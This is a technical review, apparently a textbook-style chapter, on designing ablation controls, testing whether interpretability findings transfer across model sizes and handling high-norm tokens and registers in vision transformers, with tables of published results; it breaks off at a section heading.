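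Measuring damage by rank instead of accuracy does not always shrink the content effect. In the last two stages of Swin-T, the content share is 0.44 by accuracy and 0.94 by rank. The sign of each module's effect matters here too. About 90% of the squared effect comes from the final block, where the null did more harm than the ablation, so the 0.94 does not show that nearly all the damage to the ranking came from lost content.

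### Is shuffling a fair control?

Some channels of a network carry much larger values than others. Shuffling can put a large value into a channel that is normally near zero, producing a state that no image would. This might make the shuffled control more damaging than a fair one, which would hide a real effect of the removed content or make the effect look negative.

Kousar and Zia replied with two more controls on MambaVision-T. One flips signs, which leaves every value in its own channel, so no quiet channel receives a large value. Across modules, the damage from flipping closely tracked the damage from shuffling (a rank correlation of 0.91), and the average content effect was −0.005 points, again inside the margin. This control is weaker because about half of the channels keep their sign and receive exactly the change the ablation makes.

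The other control was resample ablation, which inserts only values that the module can produce. It ranked the modules almost exactly as mean ablation did (0.96), but did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven modules and significantly less in none. This is expected if the size and position of the disturbance matter most, because the difference between two independent images has twice the variance of one image's difference from the mean, which makes the disturbance about √2 times as large. Resampling is therefore not a size-matched control, and it supports the ranking of modules but not the claim that the null and mean ablation do equal damage.

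These replies are convincing for MambaVision-T, but the paper reports neither control for DeiT-Small, whose first layer is the most suspicious case. Kousar and Zia themselves mention that layer when they discuss how harsh shuffling can be. Testing sign flips there would take little compute. A drop of about 1.4 points would mean that the large negative content effect is mostly a product of shuffling, while a drop of 10 would mean that the ablation did find an unusually harmless direction.

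The choice of control can reverse a conclusion. Tao and colleagues tested whether later blocks in Pythia-160M specifically damp the disturbance left by a missing block. At the end of training, these blocks damped it slightly more than random directions, but slightly less than real disturbances taken from other tokens. The team did not claim targeted compensation because they had decided in advance to do so only if it appeared against both controls.

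The shuffled control needs adapting for a single convolutional unit. Zeroing the wheel unit changes one channel, so the shuffled control would subtract the same amount from another channel. If that channel is at zero after a ReLU, the subtraction makes it negative, which the layer can never produce. Zeroing other units with similar activations on the same images would be a fairer control.

### How many random controls are enough?

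The result from a single shuffle can be far from the average over many. The first block of Swin-T appeared to have a content effect of +1.65 points with one shuffle, but the average over ten was +0.32. In MambaVision-B, the largest of the three MambaVision networks, three modules looked content-specific with one shuffle, but none remained significant with ten.

Even ten shuffles may be too few. The damage to Swin-T's first block varied between shuffles with a standard deviation of 1.32 points, so the average of ten has a standard error of 1.32/√10, or about 0.42, which is larger than the effect itself. Kousar and Zia count this block among the six in Swin-T where the ablation was significantly worse, but their interval reflects variation between images, not between shuffles, so five is the safer count. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the standard error is only about 0.11 points, far smaller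 than the effect of −8.7.

A more dramatic example comes from language models. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested whether certain attention heads let Pythia 1B continue a repeated pattern (after "A B … A", predict "B"). As a control, Xu removed equal numbers of randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The intact model was right 4.05% of the time. Removing one random set of heads raised accuracy to 36.05%. Removing eight other random sets gave an average accuracy of 8.02%, ranging from 0.65% to 28.30%.

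A researcher who ran only one control might have reported that these layers suppress the ability, if it was the first control, or that they are essential to it, if it was the lowest. Xu ran three follow-up experiments and found no consistent mechanism behind the rise. The same check on another model of similar size, OLMo 1B, gave values between 0.75% and 1.95% around a baseline of 1.00%, so one control would have been enough there, but a researcher could not know this without running several. Xu recommends at least five controls when the control's effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

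Ten shuffles for each of 12 modules take 120 passes through the validation set. At two minutes per pass, this comes to four hours.

### A checklist

1. Compute the mean activations on images like the test images, at the same resolution. When Kousar and Zia ran MambaVision-T on larger images, the average content effect was +0.23 points with fresh means and about zero with means from the smaller images.
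2. Match the size of the disturbance, and not only the number of parts removed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), for example, adds random features to its control until their combined contribution is about as long as that of the features under test.
3. Run at least five random controls, and preferably ten. Divide their standard deviation by the square root of their number, and add more if the result is not small beside the content effect.
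4. Use a second kind of control, such as sign flips, above all where the first does more harm than the ablation.
5. For each part, give the damage from the ablation, the damage from the control and the signed difference, in both accuracy and rank.
6. Repeat the ablation and its controls in the second network, and compare the content effects as well as the drops in accuracy.

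## Repeating the experiment on larger members of the same family

The most direct way to test whether a finding depends on size is to repeat the same intervention on several networks that differ mainly in size. Researchers have mostly done this by intervening on whole blocks. In the vision families they tested, disabling a single block reduced performance less, on average, in the larger networks. A larger network may depend less on what the block computes, in which case a finding from a small network would not transfer. The larger network may instead compute much the same thing in several places, and then the finding could still hold.

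### Resetting one block at a time

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) trained networks, then reset one layer or block at a time to its random starting weights and measured the test error without retraining. They call a layer "critical" if the reset ruins the predictions and "ambient" if it makes a negligible difference. Unlike an ablated block, a reset block still produces an output that varies with the image, but its weights no longer hold anything from training.

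The clearest size comparison comes from their 50-, 101- and 152-layer ResNets. They averaged over all blocks except the first in each stage, whose skip connection alters its input.

| Network | Blocks tested | ImageNet error, intact → one block reset (%) | Average rise (SD between blocks) | CIFAR-10 error, intact → one block reset (%) | Average rise (SD between blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
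| ResNet-50 | 12 | 34.74 → 38.54 | 3.80 (5.36) | 8.40 → 9.77 | 1.37 (1.38) |
| ResNet-101 | 29 | 32.78 → 33.84 | 1.06 (2.10) | 8.53 → 8.87 | 0.34 (0.50) |
| ResNet-152 | 46 | 31.74 → 32.42 | 0.68 (1.55) | 8.54 → 8.74 | 0.20 (0.39) |

The average damage falls on both datasets as the networks get deeper. The standard deviations are larger than the averages, which suggests that a few blocks in each network account for most of the damage. A researcher who compared one of those blocks in ResNet-50 with an ordinary block in ResNet-152 would greatly overstate the effect of size. The standard deviations also describe variation between blocks within one network, so they don't show how much the averages would vary between training runs.

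Part of the decline occurs because a deeper network divides its work among more blocks. Multiplying the average rise by the number of blocks gives ImageNet totals of about 46 points for ResNet-50, 31 for ResNet-101 and 31 for ResNet-152. The decline from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 is therefore consistent with spreading the same total over more blocks. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, however, the total itself fell by about a third. The CIFAR-10 totals follow the same pattern, at about 16, 10 and 9.

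The baseline errors are high for these architectures. This ResNet-50 misclassifies 35% of ImageNet's test images, compared with 24% for torchvision's first ResNet-50 release. Zhang and colleagues trained without batch normalisation or weight decay to limit outside influences on how the weights changed. When trained with both, their three networks had errors of 25.0%, 22.9% and 22.6%. They repeated the resets on a ResNet-50 trained with both and still found a clear contrast between ambient and critical layers, but this does not show that the size trend would also hold.

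They also trained ResNet-50 with batches of 128 images and the two deeper ImageNet networks with batches of 64, so the first increase in depth also comes with a change in batch size. Batch size is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline, because all three CIFAR-10 networks used batches of 128 and show the same decline.

A network's size relative to the difficulty of its task seems to matter more than its absolute size. Zhang and colleagues found that many ResNet-18 blocks they could reset harmlessly after training on CIFAR-10 were sensitive to resetting after training on ImageNet. They also found that in fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, resetting any layer after the first did less harm the wider the network was. Extra width helped less on CIFAR-10, which is harder but has as many classes and a similar number of training images. A large network trained on a much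 larger and harder dataset may therefore have less spare capacity than a ResNet-152 trained on ImageNet.

Public networks are rarely released with their starting weights, which the experiment requires. Zhang and colleagues also tried giving a layer new random weights instead. This reduced the fully connected networks to guessing, whichever layer they chose. In ResNets, the residual blocks that survived a reset to their starting weights also survived new random weights, so new random weights are a reasonable substitute there.

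### Three sizes of MambaVision

Kousar and Zia found a similar decline when they removed single modules from MambaVision by mean ablation. The average damage was 0.34 points in MambaVision-T, 0.21 in MambaVision-S and 0.11 in MambaVision-B, the largest of the three. These networks are 82% to 84% accurate, so the trend does not depend on weak baselines. A larger number of modules cannot explain the drop from T to S, because both have 12. The average damage fell for both types of module, from 0.18 to 0.11 to 0.06 points for the Mamba mixers and from 0.49 to 0.36 to 0.15 for the attention modules.

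Removing the first attention module of the third stage, about 40% of the way through the list of modules, did the most damage at every size. It caused losses of 1.13, 0.75 and 0.32 points, while the size-matched null caused losses of 1.29, 1.07 and 0.27 points at the same position. This is good evidence that a fragile position transfers within the family, but it does not show that the three modules perform the same function.

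Matching modules by number would have been misleading. In all three networks, L3B3 is the only module whose ablation did significantly more harm than its null, but it is the last attention module in MambaVision-T and the second to last in the other two.

Only one set of weights exists for each size, so nobody knows how much of the difference between 0.34 and 0.21 would disappear with other random seeds. The effects in the largest network are also barely measurable. An average loss of 0.11 points is a net loss of about 53 correct predictions out of 50,000, and Kousar and Zia could not distinguish the content share of that damage from sampling noise.

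### Why one block matters less in a deep network

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explain this resilience by writing out the residual stream in full. With an input x and two blocks f₁ and f₂, the output is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

In a network with two residual blocks, the signal can skip both, pass through either one, or pass through both, which makes four paths. Each further block doubles the number, so a network with n blocks has 2ⁿ paths, and removing one block leaves half of them. A plain network such as VGG has only one path.

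Veit and colleagues deleted layers from networks trained on CIFAR-10. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting a single block from a 54-block residual network made a noticeable difference only if that block lowered the image resolution, and a 66-block network trained on ImageNet behaved similarly. As they deleted more blocks from the 54-block network, the error rose smoothly, reaching around 20% after ten deletions. Performance dropped severely after twenty.

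Most paths in that network pass through 19 to 35 blocks, but the important ones seem to be shorter. Veit and colleagues measured how much of the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights during training) came through paths of each length. Almost all of it came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of the total. After d deletions from n blocks, the surviving fraction of the paths that pass through x blocks is

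C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. For paths of ten blocks in this network, the fraction is 81% after one deletion, 10% after ten and 0.5% after twenty. A network can therefore tolerate the loss of any one of its blocks and still fail when it loses many together.

Deleting one block from a network of n blocks removes a fraction x/n of the paths of length x. If the important paths stayed the same length as networks got deeper, the damage from deleting a block would be inversely proportional to the number of blocks, as it was on ImageNet between ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. This agreement is only rough, because Veit and colleagues measured the gradient at a single depth.

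The paths also depend on each other. The block f₂ applies a nonlinear function to the sum x + f₁(x), so deleting f₁ changes the output of f₂ too. If accuracy drops only slightly after one ablation, other blocks may already supply the missing information, or later blocks may change their output to compensate, which language model researchers call self-repair.

The training recipe seems to matter less than one might expect. Veit and colleagues found that skipping random blocks during training (stochastic depth) made their network only slightly more resilient, even though it should train a network to work without them. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) accepts the description of residual networks as ensembles but argues that the ensemble changes during training, typically through the scaling factor in batch normalisation. Batch normalisation cannot be necessary for the resilience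 itself, because the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained without it also tolerated most single resets.

### Redundant layers in over-large networks

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) first looked for redundancy without removing anything. They trained ResNets of many widths and depths, with ten seeds each, and compared every pair of layers using linear CKA, which measures how similarly two layers arrange the same images. In the wider and deeper networks, a long run of consecutive layers had nearly the same activations. They call this "block structure", after the square it forms in a plot of the CKA scores. It usually covers many residual blocks.

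The structure depends on a network's size relative to its training data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained on only part of CIFAR-10, the structure appeared in narrower networks too. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many categories, it appeared only at greater depths. Within the structure, a single direction accounts for most of the variation in the activations, each layer passes this direction on to the next, and linear probes hardly improve from layer to layer. Deleting residual blocks from the middle stage had little effect on accuracy in a network with the structure, but did more harm in networks without it.

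Layers at about the same proportional depth in different networks resembled each other outside the structure, but activations inside it were highly dissimilar even between networks that differed only in their random seed. A finding from a small network may therefore have no counterpart at the expected depth of a large one if that depth falls inside the structure. This would result from training an over-large network on too little data, and it might not happen in an equally large network trained on more.

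*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces the dominant direction to a small group of images with similar statistics, and this group differs between networks. The structure forms early in training, and a targeted change to the training procedure can eliminate it. Nguyen and colleagues found that subtracting the dominant direction from a trained network's activations removed most of the structure from the similarity scores. Computing the scores with and without that direction is easy and can show whether a large network has this kind of redundancy before anyone ablates its blocks.

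### Testing groups of blocks

Suppose two networks output the label "sports car" only when their total evidence for wheels is above 2. In the small network, two units supply 2 each, so removing one leaves 2 and the label changes. In the large network, eight units supply 0.5 each, so removing one leaves 3.5 and the label stays the same. Ablating a single unit therefore changes the label only in the small network, even though both networks have the same threshold.

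The result in the large network refutes the claim that removing one counterpart does similar damage, but the network may still use wheels to recognise sports cars. Removing all eight wheel units would test this. Their removal should change the answer if the network relies on wheels, but should make little difference if it has learned to recognise sports cars by their outline instead.

Kousar and Zia ran this kind of test in MambaVision by removing all the modules of one type at once. The "ratio" in the table is the damage from removing the whole group divided by the sum of the damage from removing each module alone.

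| | MambaVision-T | MambaVision-S | MambaVision-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of Mamba mixers | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Damage from removing all of them (points) | 3.90 | 3.14 | 2.42 |
| Ratio | 3.67 | 4.04 | 4.76 |
| Damage beyond the group null (points) | 2.10 | 1.60 | 2.02 |
| Number of attention modules | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Damage from removing all of them (points) | 20.58 | 9.32 | 9.10 |
| Ratio | 6.96 | 5.20 | 8.44 |
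| Damage beyond the group null (points) | 12.77 | 5.50 | 8.00 |

At every size, the group did several times as much damage as its members did separately. The ratio rises with size for the Mamba mixers, but falls and then rises for the attention modules. The rise for the mixers is uncertain because the ratio divides by a small number. The published intervals for single modules suggest that the sum for MambaVision-B, 0.51 points, has a standard error of roughly 0.1, so its ratio of 4.76 could easily be 4 or 6.

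The ratio can rise with size even if the larger network depends less on the group, because the damage from removing single modules can shrink faster than the damage from removing the whole group. MambaVision-T lost over 20 points when all its attention modules were removed, while the other two lost only about 9. The groups also differ in size, since MambaVision-S has five attention modules and MambaVision-B has seven.

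Disturbing several modules at once might do disproportionate harm regardless of what information is removed. To test this, Kousar and Zia applied scrambled disturbances to all the modules of a group at once. They used the same shuffle for every module in a stage, so that disturbances that added up before shuffling still did so afterwards. Together, the scrambled disturbances did 1.39 to 2.52 times the sum of their separate damage, well below the ratios for the real ablations. In all six groups, they did at most half as much damage as the real ablations. For single modules, the two did about the same damage on average.

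Groups of two were mostly too small to show this. In MambaVision-T, nine of the 66 pairs did significantly more damage together than separately, and all nine consisted of modules of the same type. Kousar and Zia compared the four strongest pairs with nulls, and only one did significantly more damage than its null.

Another result replicated across model sizes once it was expressed as a share of the loss from disabling the mixers. A Mamba mixer sets some of its own parameters according to the image, which is called selection. Kousar and Zia froze these parameters at their average over many images, while still letting them vary with position. MambaVision-T lost 0.79 points when they did this in all its mixers at once, which was 20% of what it lost when they disabled the mixers. The share was 32% in MambaVision-S and 28% in MambaVision-B.

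Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that layers that are ambient individually are not generally ambient when reset together. In ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, resetting all the individually ambient blocks at once gave poor results, but they could reset about half of the layers with much less harm by choosing the blocks better. They also trained new networks with all but the first block of each stage frozen at their random initial weights. On ImageNet, this raised ResNet-152's error from 31.74% to 35.75%, far less harm than resetting the same blocks together after training. The trained network depends on these blocks partly because its other parts adapted to them during training, so ablating a group of blocks shows whether that network uses them but not whether the task requires them.

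Removing enough of any network will break it, so the researcher should choose the group to remove in advance and compare the effect with that of removing a control group of the same size.

### A comparison with language models

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, asked whether circuits become more spread out as language models grow. He counted how many attention heads he had to remove to cut a model's performance on a task by 80%, following a fixed order based on how much removing each head harmed performance. He tested three models from the Pythia family, in which every head has its own keys and values (the numbers that determine what it attends to and what it copies), and three from the Qwen2.5 family, in which groups of heads share them.

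| Task | Pythia 160M, 1.4B, 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Completing sentences about John and Mary | 5, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | not able, 22, 28 | 2, 6, 6 |
| Recalling facts that all three models know | 135, 50, 93 | 1, 1, 1 |

The family made a much bigger difference than the number of parameters. However, the counts are not quite comparable, because removing one shared set of keys and values disrupts every head that uses it, or six of the twelve heads in a layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Venkatesh also acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and recipe, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the attention design.

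One result changed abruptly with model size in the Qwen2.5 family. Removing all the attention heads in the first layer reduced accuracy on facts by 36% in the smallest model, but by 97% and 93% in the two larger ones. Venkatesh calls this a phase transition. His head counts are less clear evidence, because his text gives eight removals for the smallest model and his table gives one. His control ablations were in other layers, so an equally large disturbance in the first layer might have done as much harm. If so, the abrupt change would be in where the model is fragile rather than where it recalls facts.

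The choice of test questions could also reverse a size trend. When each Pythia model was tested on all the questions it answered correctly, the number of removals fell from 36 at 1.4 billion parameters to 4 at 6.9 billion. On only the questions all three models answered correctly, it rose from 50 to 93. Larger networks answer more questions correctly, so testing each network on everything it gets right also changes the difficulty of the test.

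### Running the comparison

1. Use at least three sizes with the same training recipe and block design, such as the first torchvision releases of ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. Two sizes cannot distinguish a steady trend from an abrupt change.
2. Decide beforehand how to match depth. One rule is to compare blocks at the same fraction of the same stage. The third stage has 6, 23 and 36 blocks in these three networks, so its midpoint is block 3, block 12 and block 18 of that stage. Ablating every block and comparing the whole profile is safer than comparing one block from each.
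3. Test every network on the images that all of them classify correctly, and report the full validation set separately. Overall accuracy alone does not make networks comparable. When Nguyen and colleagues compared widened and deepened ImageNet networks with similar overall accuracy, 419 of the 1,000 classes still differed significantly.
4. Report the damage in points first, then scale it. Multiplying the average by the number of blocks shows whether the decline comes only from dividing the work more finely. Dividing by the damage from removing the whole group shows how much of the group's contribution one part carries.
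5. Run the size-matched null at every size.
6. Remove groups as well as single blocks. Use the same fraction of the blocks at each size, for instance a quarter and then a half, and give each group its own null.
7. Train several seeds at each size, or at least several small ResNets on CIFAR-10, although the variation between seeds may differ on ImageNet.
8. Write down in advance how to interpret the results. If single-block damage shrinks but the group still does much more harm than its null, the larger network probably spreads the same work over more parts. If the group's damage beyond its null shrinks towards zero too, the larger network probably relies less on what those parts compute, and the finding from the small network has not transferred.

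## Checking for behaviour that depends on size or training: high-norm tokens

Repeating an experiment on a larger network works only if both networks contain the thing under study. Some vision transformers have a few high-norm tokens that behave quite unlike the rest, while others have none. Researchers first associated these tokens with large models, but they also occur in fairly small models trained differently. An experimenter who overlooks them can easily misread the results of ablation or patching.

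### Bright spots in the background

The norm of a token is the length of its vector x, which contains d numbers:

‖x‖ = √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)

Researchers often use an attention map to visualise what a transformer relies on. The map shows how the class token's attention in the last layer is spread over the patches. In many transformers, the map for a photograph of a dog highlights a few patches of plain background instead of the dog. The shares of attention add up to 1, so the more these patches receive, the fainter the rest of the map becomes.

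*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) traced the spots to tokens with norms roughly ten times the usual size. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues worked mainly with DINOv2, a family of transformers that learn from images without labels. In the giant version, most patch tokens had norms below 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. The distribution had two peaks, so they chose 150 by hand as the cutoff for a high-norm token and noted that the right value can vary between models.

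"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compared six sizes of DINOv2, from Tiny to giant. Only the three largest (Large, Huge and giant) had high-norm tokens. In the giant network, which has 40 layers, these tokens stood out from about layer 15 onwards, and they appeared only after about a third of training. Someone who studied only the Base network, or the giant one early in training, would not have found any.

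### Reused patches and registers

Darcet and colleagues suggest that a large network, given enough training, learns to recognise patches that add little information, such as one of many patches of blue sky. It then reuses their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. In support, they found that high-norm tokens appear at patches that closely resemble their neighbours. They also trained linear probes on single tokens from the giant network.

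| What the probe predicts | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy, %) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Pixels of the patch (error, lower is better) | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class (accuracy, %) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy, %) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
| Type of car (accuracy, %) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

The high-norm tokens held less information about their own patch than other tokens did, and more about the whole image. The difference in whole-image information was small on ImageNet but very large on aircraft and cars. Later layers may not use that information.

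Darcet and colleagues retrained networks with extra tokens, called registers, that could hold this information. Registers start from a learned value and correspond to no part of the image. After retraining, the high norms appeared in the registers instead of the patches. A register predicted aircraft types about as well as the high-norm tokens it replaced (71.1% against 73.3%), and one register was enough to clean up the attention maps.

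The cleaner maps helped to find objects without using labels. With registers, success rates on one test set rose from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT3, which learns from labels. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, did slightly worse with registers. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that registers only move the concentration of attention from background patches to the added tokens.

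Registers also don't fix a related problem, which is that the patch whose vector most resembles the class token's often lies outside the main object. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found that this patch fell inside the box around the main object in 42.7% of images for an ordinary vision transformer without registers and 41.5% with them, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. The original DINO transformer scored only 45.3%, even though it has no high-norm tokens.

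Shi and colleagues tracked a Base transformer during training and found a bias towards the background from the start. They regard high norms as a late symptom of a wider tendency to represent the whole image through background patches. If they are right, a small network without high-norm tokens may still have that tendency.

### Size or training recipe?

Size alone doesn't seem to explain high-norm tokens, although the six sizes of DINOv2 suggest that it does. Darcet and colleagues also reported these tokens in the Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3. They wrote that they could not fully determine which aspects of training were responsible, but that training method, training length and model size all seemed to matter. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated much of the work on published weights and added smaller networks. The table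 combines both papers' findings on whether high-norm tokens appear.

| Training method | Small | Base | Large | Huge or giant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | No | No | not tested | not tested |
| DINOv2 | No | No | Disputed | Yes |
| OpenCLIP | not tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DeiT3 | Depends on the definition | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Size alone cannot be the cause, since the networks in the Base column are about the same size but differ in their high-norm tokens. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many high-norm tokens as the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

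Size still seems to matter within DINOv2, but comparing the published weights cannot isolate its effect because the smaller versions learned by imitating the giant one. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that a Large network trained this way reached 86.3% on ImageNet, while one trained from scratch reached 84.5%. Comparing token norms in those two networks would show whether imitation affects the norms.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also compares models of a fixed size, in this case three Large vision transformers. A massive activation is a single number in a token's vector that is far larger than nearly all the others, and a few of them are enough to give the token a high norm. The CLIP and DINOv2 versions had massive activations. The MAE version, trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, had none, although one coordinate was large in every token.

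More direct evidence that a training setting can control these values comes from *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), which describes experiments that continued a transformer's training from near the point where the scale of its activations peaked. The scale kept rising without weight decay but fell with it, even at a constant learning rate. This shows that one setting can give two networks of the same size very different norms, though it does not explain why DINOv2-B and OpenCLIP-B differ.

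### How far the reassessment goes

Baxevanakis and colleagues divided the original paper into five claims. They confirmed that large networks have high-norm tokens but rejected the idea that only networks above 300 million parameters do, citing DeiT3-S and OpenCLIP-B. OpenCLIP-B is the better counterexample because its norms form two peaks. DeiT3-S has a single peak, with most norms between 200 and 900 and a tail that reaches 1,400. In their appendix, they describe the result as visual noise rather than clear artefacts.

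They also dispute that bright spots in attention maps always correspond to high-norm tokens. In DINOv2-L, they found bright spots where the output norms looked normal, and proposed calling the tokens there "high-attention tokens" instead.

This may depend on where one measures the norm. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured it after the last layer, but that layer's attention acts on the previous layer's output. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that the largest norms in DINOv2-L drop in the last layer, so they used the second-to-last layer to identify high-norm tokens. Sun and colleagues also found massive activations in the second-to-last layer of DINOv2-L. The tokens behind the bright spots therefore probably had high norms when the last layer attended to them. Keeping the two terms apart is still sensible, but DINOv2-L is weak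 evidence that they refer to different tokens.

The definition of an "outlier" token matters most for the next two claims, which concern where high-norm tokens arise and what they contain. Baxevanakis and colleagues labelled the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each network as outliers. In the giant DINOv2, this nearly matches the 2.37% that Darcet and colleagues found above their cutoff. But the rule labels 2% of tokens as outliers in any network, even one whose tokens all have about the same norm.

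| ImageNet accuracy of a probe on one token (%) | Ordinary tokens | Top 2% by norm |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-giant | 50.0 | 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2 | 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2 | 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 55.6 | 57.0 |

Results from the first three networks support the claim that these tokens contain more information about the whole image. In those networks, the top 2% also tended to come from patches that resemble their neighbours. DINOv2-S has no separate group of high-norm tokens. It showed almost no difference in the probe and the opposite pattern for similarity to neighbouring patches. Baxevanakis and colleagues reasonably treat it as a contrasting case.

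The results for local information are less consistent. In DINOv2-S, the 2% of tokens with the largest norms predicted their own position less accurately than other tokens did (19.2% against 28.1%), and Baxevanakis and colleagues count this as evidence that the finding extends to smaller networks. But DINOv2-S has no high-norm group, so the result shows only that tokens with larger norms hold less information about position. In OpenCLIP-B, the top 2% predicted their exact position slightly more often than other tokens did (8.2% against 6.8%), although their errors were larger on average. Baxevanakis and colleagues say they give priority to accuracy, and by that measure the OpenCLIP-B result is evidence against the claim.

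Transformers that process images in stages gave different results again. In one small staged network, PVT-b2, the 2% of tokens with the highest norms predicted their position perfectly but predicted the ImageNet class worse than ordinary tokens did. A finding about what high-norm tokens contain in a plain vision transformer should therefore not be expected to hold in a staged one.

The last claim is that registers clean up attention maps without reducing accuracy. Baxevanakis and colleagues confirmed this in DINOv2, but could not test it elsewhere because no other family has published register versions. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points at all four sizes. Small and Base improved even though they have no high-norm tokens at the output. This suggests that registers also improve accuracy for some other reason, or that the separately trained networks differ by chance.

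It is safer to choose the cutoff for high-norm tokens separately for each network, by plotting the token norms and placing the cutoff in the gap between two groups. If there is no gap, the network has no distinct high-norm group to study. A fixed cutoff would not work for every network. A cutoff of 150 suits DINOv2-giant, but almost every token in DeiT3-S exceeds it, and Jiang and colleagues used 75 for OpenCLIP-B.

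Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) still used a percentage cutoff in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, labelling the top 2.37% of tokens in layer 8 of DINOv2-Small as outliers. They trained a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features) on those tokens. Removing the five most active features lowered the similarity between the original and altered patch representations by only 0.31%. Removing the five most active register features from the version of the network with registers lowered it by 48.17%.

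The first number is weak evidence about high-norm tokens in a giant network, because the tokens in question may just be the upper end of an ordinary distribution of norms. The second is also hard to interpret, because removing the five least active register features did almost the same damage (47.05%). Varma and colleagues caution that results from one layer of the Small network do not establish what happens at other layers or sizes.

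### Moving the high norms to another token

Jiang and colleagues asked what creates high-norm tokens. In OpenCLIP-B, the high norms appear suddenly after the MLP of one layer near the middle of the network. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at the affected positions. To find such neurons automatically and test what they do, they used the following procedure:

1. Run many images and record the positions of the high-norm tokens.
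2. For each MLP neuron up to about the layer where the high norms appear, average its activation at those positions.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest averages. Jiang and colleagues call them register neurons and kept 10 in OpenCLIP-B and 45 in DINOv2-L.
4. Run a new image. For each of these neurons, copy its highest activation to a chosen position and set its activation to zero everywhere else.

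The high norm and the attention moved to the chosen position. When Jiang and colleagues instead changed the same number of randomly chosen neurons in OpenCLIP-B, nothing comparable happened, even when they copied in activations as high as those of the register neurons. So the effect depends on which neurons are changed, not only on how high their activations are.

They then added an extra token of zeros to the input and moved the high norms there, which gave a trained network a register without retraining. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3% in OpenCLIP-B, 76.4% in OpenCLIP-L and 86.3% in DINOv2-L. On the object-finding test, DINOv2-L improved from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% that the version trained with registers scored. OpenCLIP hardly changed, as in the earlier experiments with trained registers.

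Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to test causally the claim that high-norm tokens lose local information. CLIP can misclassify a photograph if someone writes a misleading word on it. When they moved the high norms onto the patches with the writing, the success rate of these attacks fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Covering the writing in the image instead reduced it to 7.6%.

The method therefore worked with two training recipes and at two sizes, although only OpenCLIP allows a comparison of sizes within a recipe. The mechanism, a small set of MLP neurons that create the high norms, transferred between networks, but its location did not. The norms rise around the middle of OpenCLIP-B's 12 layers but almost three-quarters of the way through DINOv2-L's 24. Each network also needed its own cutoff and number of neurons. Jiang and colleagues did not test the smaller DINOv2 networks, which may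 have no high-norm tokens to move.

### Removing a constant

Jiang and colleagues also set the register neurons to zero without moving their activity elsewhere, and OpenCLIP-B's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Accuracy returned to 71.3% when they gave each attention head one additional key and value, the same for every image. The drop therefore came from losing the constant effect of high-norm tokens on attention, rather than any information those tokens held about the particular image.

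Sun and colleagues had found the same thing with massive activations, first in language models. When they set at most four activations in one layer of LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on a set of language tasks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set each activation to its own mean instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The largest activation averaged about 2,557 and typically varied by only 141, so setting it to zero moved it about 18 times as far as setting it to its mean. In the Large CLIP transformer, setting the two largest activations to zero also caused a significant drop in accuracy, while setting them to their means had a negligible effect.

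As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of ordinary-sized activations in the language models and saw no drop in performance. The result with the mean is convincing, but this control is weak because an ordinary activation in these models is about 0.2, so zeroing it barely disturbs the network.

One study proposes that registers are also constants, contrary to the explanation by Darcet and colleagues. It tested this by replacing every register at every layer with its mean over 10,000 images, which removed all information about the particular image. Accuracy changed from 81.9% to 81.7%, from 84.8% to 85.0% and from 86.3% to 86.2% in the three smaller DINOv2 networks, and did not change in the giant one. This result transfers across sizes better than almost any other on the subject.

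The two explanations are partly compatible. Probes can read the type of aircraft from a high-norm token or a register, but ImageNet classification does not seem to depend on that information, though other outputs might. When Varma and colleagues replaced two of the four registers in DINOv2-Small with their means, the similarity of the patch representations dropped by about 0.5. A similar change may have occurred in the experiment by Sun and colleagues without affecting accuracy, or the two interventions may differ in some detail. Measuring both accuracy and similarity in the same run would help settle this.

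### Before ablating or patching a token

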